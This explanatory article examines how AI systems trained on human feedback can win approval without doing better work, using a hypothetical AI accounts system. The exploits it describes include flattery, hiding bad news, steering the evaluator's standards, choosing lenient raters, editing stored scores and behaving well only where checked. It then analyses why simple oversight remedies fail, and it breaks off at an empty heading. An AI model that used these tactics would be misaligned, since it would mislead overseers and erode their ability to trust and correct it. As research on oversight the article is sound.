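# Human feedback for highly capable AI: how it is exploited and why simple fixes fail

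## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of how those systems behave. A person compares samples of a system's behaviour and indicates which are better, and a training algorithm then makes the preferred kind of behaviour more frequent. The method suits goals that people can recognise but would struggle to define, such as a helpful answer or a graceful movement. Its modern form dates from 2017, when researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to video games and simulated robots. Developers now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems.

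People can also approve of the wrong thing. The usual illustration is an early experiment by the method's developers, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a person judged videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the hand held nothing. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

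### Once round the loop

Researchers call the system being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions or outputs. The policy acts, and the evaluator (the person whose judgement counts, or a stand-in for that person) sees some of what it did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which the evaluator saw two clips, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator formed a belief about what had happened in them, then judged that one was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. Contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task averaged three to five seconds per pair. The software stored these judgements, except for pairs the evaluator could not compare. This record is the approval signal, and it is the only information about the evaluator's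 opinion that the rest of the training process receives.

Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much to pay people to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the human answers, and used it to score the policy in the evaluator's place. A learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the predicted score, the policy produced new clips, and the cycle repeated. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the behaviour. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. A reward function that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

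With language models, people compare answers to a prompt instead of clips. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on good answers written by people, and finally collect comparisons between the model's own answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that this last step is appealing because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A separate reward model is common but not necessary, since some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, adjust the policy directly on the comparisons.

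### From comparisons to scores

A comparison shows which of two outputs the evaluator preferred. It does not show how good either one is, and a learning algorithm needs a number. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r, and makes the chance that an evaluator prefers A to B depend on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

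Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that evaluators choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. As Liu and colleagues point out, a reward model can therefore learn only the differences between scores from comparisons. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation. If evaluators choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the scores that make those choices most probable are about 1 apart.

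The same arithmetic rewards a fake that evaluators believe is real. Suppose a convincing fake grasp beats a real but awkward one in 60 comparisons out of 100. The best-fitting scores then put the fake about 0.4 above the real one. The reward model is trained to predict what evaluators choose, so by that standard these scores are correct. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the predicted preference for any clip at 95%. This accounts for random errors, but if evaluators consistently make the same mistake, the data look exactly as they would if people liked fake grasps.

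### Why selecting for the measure selects for error

The true value of an outcome, in the sense that matters here, is how good it is by the evaluator's own standards if the evaluator were fully informed. The measured reward is whatever number the loop assigns to it. The gap between them can simply be called error:

measured reward = true value + error

An output can earn a high measured reward because it is good or because the measurement has a large error in its favour. The highest-ranked outputs tend to owe their position to both. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats this as the most basic form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure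 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The basic form affects every inexact measure.

The amount of harm depends on how the errors are distributed. In a mild case, true value and error are independent and both normally distributed around zero, with variances of, say, 4 and 1. The expected true value is then four fifths of the measured reward. An output that scores 5 has an expected true value of 4 and an expected error of 1, while one that scores 10 has 8 and 2. The error grows with the score, but so does the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome benign. Among the highest scorers, the correlation between measure and goal fades towards zero, yet selecting for higher scores still produces better results.

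Selecting for a high score can do harm when very large errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so pushing the measure higher does damage. By their rule of thumb for such cases, if the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the best 49% of candidates can already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Training a capable policy can easily amount to stricter selection than the top 1%.

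Worse, errors can depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors accompany low true values, so the true value falls towards its minimum as the measured reward rises. The fake grasp is such a case because it is worthless as a grasp but rewarded as a successful one, so its entire reward is error. Mathematics cannot determine which case applies to a particular feedback scheme, because that depends on what errors its evaluators and models make and which of those errors the policy can find.

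Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the true value stays the same or falls. Experimenters have measured how the two diverge when a policy trains against a reward model for too long. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves far from the starting model. According to Liu and colleagues, this helps keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

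### Where signal and value separate

Error can enter at four places in the loop, and they call for different repairs.

One is what the evaluator sees. The camera showed the robot hand from a single angle, which made a grasp and a near miss look alike. This is called partial observability, and theorists have since proved results about how it affects training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classes it as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Even a full view may not be enough, because an evaluator who lacks the time or attention to take in what is on the screen is in much the same position as one who cannot see it.

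The judgement also depends on what the evaluator believes or wants. Someone may see every line of a mathematical proof and lack the competence to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this problem as a simple formula. A person cares about certain features of an outcome, each with a weight. The true value is the sum of each weight times the degree to which the feature is present. The judgement is the same sum, but with the degree to which the person believes each feature is present. In the hand example, with a weight of 1 on "the object is held", the true value is 0 and the judgement is 1, so the judgement is wrong even though the person's values are sound.

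Evaluators' goals and preferences can also distort their feedback. Casper and colleagues note that many evaluators are paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, and that the people companies hire differ from the general population. Evaluators may also have biases that a policy can learn to pander to. This is called sycophancy, where the policy tells people what they want to hear because they rate it well. Casper and colleagues consider the fact that people can be misled a fundamental limit of RLHF, which no improvement within the method will fully remove.

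The signal can go wrong at a third place, when the judgement is recorded, even if the judgement itself is sound. RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* observes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. More drastically, the system might interfere with the record itself. In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, distinguished this from ordinary gaming of a reward model and listed the parts a system might interfere with, including the human feedback, the reward model's code and the memory that holds the reward. Super Mario World, for example, lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so a system could in theory give itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues found the examples known at the time somewhat contrived. The broader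 term "feedback tampering" covers influence on the evaluator as well as on the channel that stores the judgement. A more accurate reward model does not protect against a system that can rewrite the data or the score, so Leike and colleagues looked to software and hardware security instead.

Finally, the reward model may fit the recorded judgements well and still be wrong about new situations. DeepMind (2017) described this problem in training runs where human feedback stopped early. The policy kept exploring, so the reward model had to extrapolate to situations that nobody had judged, and its estimates were sometimes too high. In the table-tennis game Pong, one policy learned to knock the ball back and forth endlessly because this scored better than winning or losing a point. The failure came from missing feedback rather than fooled evaluators, any of whom could have spotted the fault if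 asked to judge the new behaviour.

### Permission while a system runs

People also approve actions by AI systems that are already in use. For example, Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This approval lets one action go ahead but, unlike a judgement used in training, doesn't change how the policy tends to act afterwards unless the developer trains on the users' answers.

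Writers on oversight also distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* defines the first as a system doing what a human tells it to do, and the second as a system acting by itself while a human watches and may override it. It also proposes a hybrid in which the system consults a person about, say, 0.001% of its decisions and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said. This puts something very like a reward model, with its prediction errors, into the running system.

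Asking a human for permission does not require a reward model, but it depends just as heavily on what the human sees and believes, and on whether they are still paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users accept 97% of permission prompts and announced that manual review would no longer be the default on most paid plans. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but it does mean that an approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the request.

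### Selected for approval, or aiming at it

Training makes whatever behaviour scored well more common, so all of these failures can occur in a system that isn't trying to win approval. Selective breeding similarly gives a flock longer wool without the sheep intending it. The robot hand hovered in front of the camera because hovering had scored well, and nothing in the published account suggests that the robot represented the evaluator.

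A system that aims at approval would choose its actions using some internal model of what brings approval. In training, it might be impossible to tell apart from a system that has only learned a habit of hovering. But if the evaluators install a second camera, the system with the habit keeps hovering until new feedback trains the habit away. The system that aims at approval, if it knows about the camera, can switch at once to something that looks right from both angles. If it could reach the file of ratings, it would also have a reason to edit the file, even if nothing like that had come up in training.

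Knowing the reward is not enough to know what a trained system pursues. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward that the system appears to be pursuing, judging by its behaviour. They were mainly concerned with training that falls short, for instance because the system explored too little. But the gap also means that a system trained on approval could end up pursuing approval, the task itself, or something else that happened to correlate with both.

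Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar distinction in their taxonomy of Goodhart effects. Some of these effects require only selection on an imperfect measure, while the adversarial kind requires an agent with its own goals. An exploit that appears during training is therefore good evidence that the signal was faulty, but rather weak evidence about what the system is trying to achieve. Behaviour that adapts to a new evaluator or a new blind spot before any further training has rewarded the change would be stronger evidence that the system is pursuing a goal.

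## Reasoned cases: how a system can gain approval without doing better

Suppose a firm hands its accounts to an AI system. The system records invoices, pays suppliers, chases late payments and writes a monthly report. The finance director reads the report, looks into anything odd and scores the month's work out of ten, and the developer trains the system on those scores. The true value of the work is the score the director would give with full knowledge, including whether the books are accurate, whether the firm can pay its bills and what an auditor will find next spring. The firm and its figures are imaginary, but the example can illustrate most of the exploits that researchers have worked out by argument.

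### A better-looking month

Accounting requires judgement. If customers owe the firm £1 million, someone has to estimate how much of it they will never pay. An estimate of 2% makes profit £40,000 higher than an estimate of 6%, although no extra money has come in. A director who sees a profitable month will probably score it well, so training on the scores favours the optimistic estimate. The score depends on what the evaluator sees, as it did when the robot hand hovered in front of the camera. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives examples from other kinds of work. A system rewarded for scientific findings might get the most reward by falsifying data. One rewarded for making money on the stock market might manipulate prices, and one rewarded for popular software might make the software addictive.

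Flattery can sway the director's judgement without changing the figures. Perhaps the director pushed through a price rise in March and believes that it rescued the firm's margins. A report that credits the price rise will please the director more than one that credits cheaper materials, even if cheaper materials were the reason. Ngo and colleagues note that this kind of sycophancy already appears in language models trained with RLHF. The damage can outlast the month, because the director will base later decisions on a belief that the system was well placed to correct.

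A report can also leave out a dispute with a supplier even though every sentence in it is true. The accounts system has an advantage over the robot hand here, because it writes the report and so largely decides what the director sees, whereas the researchers chose where the robot hand's camera stood. Suppose the director takes off two points for a disclosed dispute and six for a concealed one that is discovered. Concealing the dispute then earns a higher average score as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. If the chance is one in ten, concealment loses 0.6 points on average, compared with 2 for disclosure.

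### When the quality lies in how the work was done

Some work can't be judged from the finished product alone. For example, a system asked for next year's cash forecast might go through every contract, or it might add 3% to last year's figures. Even if the two forecasts were identical, only the first would give the director a good reason to rely on it.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, calls this the informed oversight problem. In his example, an evaluator asks an AI system for original art and receives a fine picture that closely copies a work the evaluator has never seen. The picture would deserve a high score if it were original, but as a copy it deserves almost none. To score it correctly, the evaluator has to know what the system drew on. If the system looked up other paintings in an external store while it worked, the evaluator can check which ones. But the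 network may instead have memorised the painting during training. The evaluator would then have no lookups to check and would need another way to find out what the system had learned.

Even a clever evaluator can be exploited in this way. *Informed oversight*, a 2016 LessWrong post by jessicat, explains why, using a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y), its estimate of y's real worth, U(y). This works if the estimate is efficient relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict which way B will be wrong. From A's point of view, raising the reward is then the same task as raising the real worth. However, A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had, and may therefore know something about y that B's estimate misses.

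In the Sudoku example, A has to hand in part of a filled-in grid, and the part is good only if it belongs to some complete solution. Unlike newspaper Sudokus, the puzzle has to be large and have many solutions. A solves the whole grid and hands in one corner. B can also solve the puzzle, perhaps faster, but most of B's solutions differ from A's, so B can't use them to determine whether A's corner belongs to a valid grid. B therefore has no good way to reward a correct corner more than a plausible guess.

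In the Sudoku case, oversight fails even though B, the overseer, is more intelligent than A, because A knows one particular thing that B does not. The danger is often explained instead by the system being more intelligent than its overseers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this comparison in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026: people overseeing a much more intelligent system would be like a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Such a gap in intelligence surely makes oversight harder, but oversight can fail without it. The accounts system could have many advantages like A's. Training on years of transactions might enable it to recognise customers who are about to default, without giving the director any way to see the same pattern.

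Some qualities are even harder to reward because nobody can document them. Another of jessicat's examples is a picture of a cat that must not contain a hidden message. If B cannot tell clean pictures from ones with a hidden message, it has to score them alike, and A has no reason to keep them clean. One commenter on *Informed oversight* pointed out that the Sudoku is different because A can justify its answer by handing over the full solution, which B can easily reward. A short proof can show that a picture contains a message, but not that it is clean. The director faces both situations. The system can show that a payment was due by attaching the invoice, but nothing it could attach would show that none of the month's payments went to a company secretly owned by an employee. A single example would refute that claim, but the director depends on the system to find it.

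The director could refuse to approve anything that comes without an intelligible explanation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Christiano described the drawback of that policy. He imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that people can't understand. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

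### Too late, and too much

The director scores the system's work for March in the first week of April. Suppose the firm buys £200,000 of goods a month and pays for them after 30 days. If the system starts paying after 90 days instead, the bank balance ends up about £400,000 higher than it would have been, and the firm appears to have plenty of cash. Some months later, the suppliers demand cash in advance or raise their prices. By then the good scores are already in the training data, and the bad scores that follow may count against whatever the system was doing in the autumn. This is another case of partial observability, but a second camera would not help because the consequences have not happened yet when the director gives the score.

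Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, model a similar delay in online commerce. A platform repeatedly offers one of several products to a user who learns their quality slowly. Some products have "glossiness", attributes that make them look more attractive than they are, and AI tools help the platform learn which products these are. In the model, AI benefits users if the gloss wears off quickly and can harm them if it lasts. The settings differ, but the comparison suggests that whether training discourages a bad decision in the accounts system depends on how long the decision goes on looking good, relative to the time between ratings. If late payment upset the suppliers within a fortnight, it would lower March's score and training would discourage it.

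An evaluator with access to everything can still miss errors when there is too much to review in full. If a month has 40,000 transactions, 20 of them wrong, and the director opens 200 at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 10%. The firm's business sets the number of transactions, but volume becomes part of an exploit when the system's own choices affect how much there is to check. The director may ask fewer questions about complicated accounts than about simple ones, and a month with few questions feels like a good month. Ngo and colleagues expect evaluation to become harder as systems produce long documents, code that may have security flaws, and long-term predictions.

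### Working on the director

Each quarter the director sets targets for the system, such as collecting customers' debts within 30 days. The system can earn a good score by meeting the target or by getting an easier one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* argues that a highly capable system will have a reason to influence its users whenever its goal involves dealing with them, unless its designers specifically prevent this. His entry *User maximization* traces one version of this problem to how designers state the goal. Suppose they build a system to choose whatever makes it most likely to carry out the user's instructions. If the formula treats the instructions as fixed, the system can do better only by working better, but if it treats them as a variable that the system's actions can affect, the system can also do better by getting the user to give easier instructions.

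Suppose the accounts system has a 60% chance of meeting the 30-day target and would have a 95% chance of meeting a 50-day one. If it persuades the director to accept 50 days by writing a few gloomy paragraphs about the economy, its chance of success rises by 35 percentage points, whereas better debt collection might raise it by five.

Steering is harder to classify as an exploit than flattery is. A director who learned that the system had flattered them would probably withdraw the score, but one who has sincerely come to think that 50 days is acceptable might learn exactly how the system influenced them and still stand by the score. By their new standard, it contains no error. To call this an exploit, we have to judge it by the director's earlier standard or have some view about which influences on people's standards are legitimate. That view is hard to state, because good advice changes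 people's standards too.

If several people can give approval, the system may be able to get its way by choosing whom to ask. For example, the director's deputy might approve write-offs that the director would question. The system might also choose when to ask, since a request may be approved faster on the afternoon before a holiday. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will decide between becoming a banker and a doctor by asking one parent. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10, and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents agree, the child will get the same answer from either one and cannot affect it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on facts about the world. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the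 child can choose the career by deciding which parent to ask. The learning process is then riggable, meaning that the learner's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with.

Preventing a shift in the average is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each goal has a one-half chance whether or not the agent swaps, so the average stays the same. But the agent can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues attribute such problems to systems learning their goal while pursuing it, which makes human feedback itself a target for optimisation. The accounts system is in this position whenever it can decide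 how and when to ask for permission.

The scores are stored in a file, and a system with broad rights over the firm's software might be able to change them. In the extreme form of this, which researchers call wireheading, an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of earning the reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) discusses wireheading alongside "delusion boxes", which an agent uses to feed itself false observations.

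The part of the feedback process that a system would interfere with depends on what it has come to pursue. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between a doubter and a more pessimistic partner, describes what a very capable system might do if it pursued whatever produces its ratings. The system might stage the few scenes that the raters look at and neglect everything else, physically force the raters to press the approval button, or take over the software and fill the database with approvals. In the accounts case, the corresponding targets are the monthly report, the director and the file of scores.

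### How much skill, and how much intent

The exploits vary considerably in how capable a system has to be to use them. Most could arise from training on approval alone, without the system intending anything. The capability levels given here are rough judgements based on how each exploit works.

| Exploit | Weak point | Capability needed | How it can arise without intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making results look better | What the evaluator sees | Low | Hopeful estimates score well |
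| Flattery | What the evaluator believes or wants | Low, enough to pick up the evaluator's views | Agreement scores well |
| Leaving out bad news | What the evaluator sees | Low | Reports with less bad news score well |
| Shortcuts that the product does not reveal | What the evaluator knows about the process | Moderate | Shortcuts score as well as careful work, so training does not remove them |
| Harm after the rating | What the evaluator can see yet | Low to stumble on, high to plan | The score arrives before the cost |
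| More than a person can check | The evaluator's time and attention | Moderate | Complicated work draws fewer objections |
| Steering what the evaluator wants | The evaluator's standards | Moderate over repeated contact, high to plan | Reports that lower expectations lead to better scores |
| Choosing whom or when to ask | Who judges, and in what state | Moderate, with some control over requests | Requests to the lenient deputy succeed more often |
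| Interfering with the record | The stored signal | Usually high, and it needs access | The system stumbles on the access during training |

The last column rests on a point from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment. Christiano had hoped that an evaluator who was smarter than the system, and could follow some of its thinking, would notice it preparing an attack on the evaluation. Dai replied that there might be no attack to notice. The system could be thinking about something unrelated that happened to trigger a flaw in the evaluator's judgement. Training would then strengthen that way of thinking because it scored well. Training finds the flaw over a great many trials, so someone who reads the system's reasoning sees no plan to exploit it.

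For instance, suppose that 1% of the accounts system's reports happen to describe bad debts as "seasonal", and that the word tends to make the director less doubtful. If each round of training raises the odds of such a report by 20%, about half of all reports will use the word after 25 rounds. The doubter in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* accepts that false statements can spread in this way. Raters discourage the misrepresentations they catch but reinforce those they miss, so accidental misrepresentations can develop into sophisticated deception.

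One reply to Dai was that training changes a system gradually, so people who inspected successive versions could find where a bad habit began and retrain from just before that point. Dai was not persuaded, because a training process may be simple but can use far more computing power than the system it trains, and future training methods may be less simple. The disagreement seems to depend on whether anyone would find the early forms of an exploit suspicious. People would probably be suspicious of a crude lie but not of the word "seasonal".

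What a system knows about its own position affects how it exploits approval. Ngo and colleagues use the term situational awareness for a policy's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including how its supervisors will react, when choosing actions. A policy with high situational awareness could keep accurate books wherever it predicted the director would look and cut corners elsewhere. Even this pattern would not prove intent. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve, came to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

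### Honest systems can exploit approval too

Some writers on alignment argue that the director's power to reject bad ideas would not be enough, even if the accounts system never deceived the director. Suppose the system considers a thousand plans for the coming year, would describe any of them truthfully, and proposes the one the director is most likely to approve, which is to sell the firm's warehouse and rent it back. The proposal gives the correct figures and includes the risks. But choosing the plan most likely to be approved favours whatever the director tends to overlook or overvalue, just as choosing the highest measured reward favours error. True statements in the right order can be very persuasive, and the search for such a plan is enough to find a persuasive one, even if the system never had a manipulative thought.

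King Midas made this kind of mistake. He did want gold, but he forgot that he would also want to eat. The director might make a different kind of mistake by approving a procedure, such as a plan under which the system reviews the firm's goals every quarter and revises them based on what it has learned. Each revision sounds sensible and the director hears about all of them, yet after five years the firm could be pursuing goals that nobody there would have chosen at the start.

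A sceptic can fairly ask why a plan is bad if the person it is meant to serve approves of it and has not been deceived. The usual answer is that approval at one moment is only one piece of evidence about what someone values. Their behaviour and their opinion of the decision years later are also evidence, and selecting strongly for present approval can make it diverge from both. This seems right, but it does not settle how to weigh the evidence when it conflicts. Even later approval is hard to interpret if the director's standards have changed in the meantime.

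A system cannot follow a stricter rule against ever misleading anyone in any way, because almost anything it tells the director will bring some of the director's beliefs closer to the truth and push others further from it. For example, a true sentence about the warehouse's high price may leave the director too relaxed about the rent. The system could follow a rule against misleading people about things that matter to them, but only if it knew what those things were, and that is a large part of the original problem. However, this argument applies only to eliminating deception and then optimising for approval with no other safeguard, which hardly anyone proposes.

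### From incentive to behaviour

Field reports that Hinton and Christiano said at the Toronto lectures that RLHF gives an AI system an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people. We can establish by reasoning that this incentive exists, but it is much harder to reason out how often a trained system will follow it.

The doubter in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that human ratings reward a mixture of looking good and being good. Early in training, a system has no detailed picture of how people rate it, so it might first learn simple aversions, such as an aversion to hurting people, and then keep them. The other speaker answers that whenever looking good and being good differed in training, a system that aimed for high ratings would have scored higher.

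The effect of feedback depends on how the system generalises from it. Suppose the director marks the accounts system down for hiding a supplier dispute, and later for hiding a tax demand. The system might learn to disclose problems or to hide only those the director is unlikely to find, since both lessons fit the scores equally well.

Ngo and colleagues urge caution in reasoning about phenomena that nobody has cleanly observed or formalised. They still think such reasoning is necessary, partly because neural networks are hard to inspect and new behaviours can appear with little warning.

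People who work closely with current systems have reported both reassuring and worrying impressions, though the two remarks below don't measure how often systems behave well or badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. An incentive to exploit approval can therefore coexist with behaviour that an expert finds mostly good. A year later, Christiano told the Toronto audience that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

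Greater capability does not settle whether a system will exploit its feedback either, because it improves both exploits and honest work. An optimistic estimate of bad debts adds little to the score if honest bookkeeping already earns nine out of ten, but the same trick could add several points on a job the system cannot yet do well. The outcome also depends on whether the system ever tries the trick during training and whether the director reads the footnotes, so two firms could train the same system with the same scoring scheme and end up with very different accounts.

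## Reasoned cases: why the obvious feedback designs fail

A finance director who suspects the accounts system of chasing approval will probably soon think of punishing concealment, adding a second reviewer, requiring explanations, or delaying the score until after the audit. Each of these remedies blocks at least one exploit. Researchers have examined such remedies in thought experiments, assuming that one is in place and asking what behavior would then score well.

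### Punishing what comes to light

Punishment works well on behaviour that the evaluator usually catches. The six-point penalty for concealing the supplier dispute was too small because the director would seldom discover the concealment. The director could raise the penalty, following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment has to be larger. The alignment researcher William Saunders builds a scheme on this rule in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If the penalty is inversely proportional to the chance of detection, and large enough, a forbidden action has a negative expected reward however rarely the evaluator catches it. Since disclosing the dispute loses two points, the penalty for concealing it would have to exceed 20 points if the chance of discovery were one in ten, and 2,000 points if it were one in a thousand.

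Saunders tests the scheme on plagiarism. A system writes critical essays using a library so large that the evaluator can compare each essay with only a few books. If the evaluator picks those books at random, there is always some chance that they include a copied essay's source, so a large enough penalty makes copying not worth the risk.

But a huge penalty also hurts honest systems. If the director wrongly accuses one honest report in a thousand, a 2,000-point penalty means an honest system loses two points a month on average. Saunders describes a subtler distortion. A system that has not read the whole library might write an essay that resembles some book by accident. This is more likely with an essay on Shakespeare than with one on an obscure blog post, so the system picks the blog post even if people would get more from the Shakespeare essay. The system also gains by choosing actions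 that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Saunders can reduce these side effects if the evaluator knows the chance of detection, but admits that this chance is hard to estimate.

A penalty for cheating, however large, won't deter a system if there is no chance of being caught. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote to accompany a longer post, gives an example. Developers can stage tempting opportunities to cheat and punish a system that takes them, which should make it warier of real opportunities too. But the system might find a security hole that it recognises only because it knows things about computer hardware that no engineer knows. It could then be fairly confident that the hole is not a trap, since nobody could have set it.

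### More evaluators, or better ones

Averaging scores from a panel of reviewers reduces random errors but not errors the reviewers share. Suppose each reviewer's score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging 25 independent reviewers cuts that to 0.4. But if all 25 overrate optimistic forecasts by one point, the average will too. A policy can gain that point on every report by making its forecasts optimistic, whereas it can do little to exploit random errors.

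The director might therefore choose reviewers who differ in their knowledge, politics and temperament. Cotra thinks this could help, because a system that does not know who will judge it may sometimes do best by being honest. However, a capable system can look for clues about the reviewer, and flattery works on almost everyone. Varied reviewers might even make matters worse by rewarding the system for working out what each one wants, when a simple habit of honesty might have been enough on a narrower set of tasks.

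Cotra bases the case for diverse training data on an experiment in which an agent learned to collect gems in a maze. Every gem in training was yellow, and the agent turned out to seek yellow things rather than gems. Gems of many colours would probably have prevented this. The lesson is hard to apply to human feedback because approval is present in every rated example. Developers can vary who approves and what they approve, but without an independent check on the work, they cannot show the system cases in which good work and well-rated work differ.

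Developers could also use better-informed reviewers. Cotra imagines a system that answers questions from third-graders while sixth-graders score its honesty, then answers sixth-graders while ninth-graders score it, and so on. Perhaps it would learn that someone better informed is always watching. But the developer eventually runs out of better-informed people, and a system that understands this can always act as if the best available reviewers were judging it. If the Catholic Church had trained a system in the 1400s, even the brightest scholars would have marked it down for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. The approach works where the best reviewers can recognise any error the system might make. A good auditor may come close to that with a small firm's books, but probably not with a ten-year economic forecast.

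### Explanations that please

An evaluator who cannot judge a piece of work unaided can ask the system to explain it. Christiano suggested adding together two rewards, one for the action and one for how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that these rewards can conflict. Suppose the system produces a picture that copies a work the evaluator has never seen. The evaluator would give the picture 8 points without an explanation but only 1 after learning that it was copied, plus up to 3 for a good explanation. The system therefore earns 8 points if it says nothing and at most 4 if it reveals the copying. A system trained this way will tend to withhold damaging explanations, or to choose actions because they are easy to explain well.

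Saunders proposes that the evaluator score the action before reading its explanation, but with all earlier explanations in mind. The evaluator then rewards the explanation only for new information. The first time the system copies a picture and confesses, it earns 8 points for the picture and 3 for the confession. If it tries the same trick again, it earns 1 point for the picture and nothing for the explanation. The developer treats each picture as a separate round of training, so the system has no reason to keep a trick secret now to use it later.

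Saunders acknowledges that this arrangement has gaps. The system gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. There may be a period when the system can perform a trick but cannot yet explain it. The arrangement also requires the evaluator to draw a general lesson from each explanation, so it will not help against a trick that yields no such lesson.

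People also have to judge the explanations. Cotra expects this to go well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort, and less well in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument may be wrong. Evaluators can even be wrong about what counts as good evidence. The medieval Church would have rewarded arguments from scripture, and a director who trusts charts will reward explanations that use them.

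### Late scores and frozen scores

If the director had waited until autumn to score the decision to pay suppliers late, the score would have reflected the suppliers' reaction. Waiting need not delay training. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, suggests that developers would naturally give a provisional score at once and revise it as they learned more, partly because this would make the system better at long-range planning.

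Such revisions catch harm that surfaces late, but they also reward the system for whatever produces a high score after the last revision, including hiding the harm for longer and influencing how people interpret it. Carl Shulman raises a further problem in the discussion below Cotra's post. Developers may hope to keep a system safe by having it care only about short tasks, but if someone might rewrite its scores months later, even that system has a reason to care who will control the records by then. Revising scores in hindsight therefore works best when harm soon becomes obvious and the system has little influence over how people interpret it.

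The director could instead collect a large set of careful ratings once, fit a reward model to them and never ask for more. The system then cannot flatter the raters or rig its goal by choosing whom to ask. But as the policy changes, it reaches situations that nobody rated, like the endless Pong rally. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a similar failure in a language model that OpenAI trained on an automatic score for positive sentiment. The model came to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about them whatever the prompt. Any reader would have objected to the repetition.

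Frozen ratings are enough only if they cover everything the policy might learn to do. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends labelling a random sample of real cases for as long as the system is in use. This keeps the ratings relevant, but it again gives the system live raters to influence.

### Locks and vetoes

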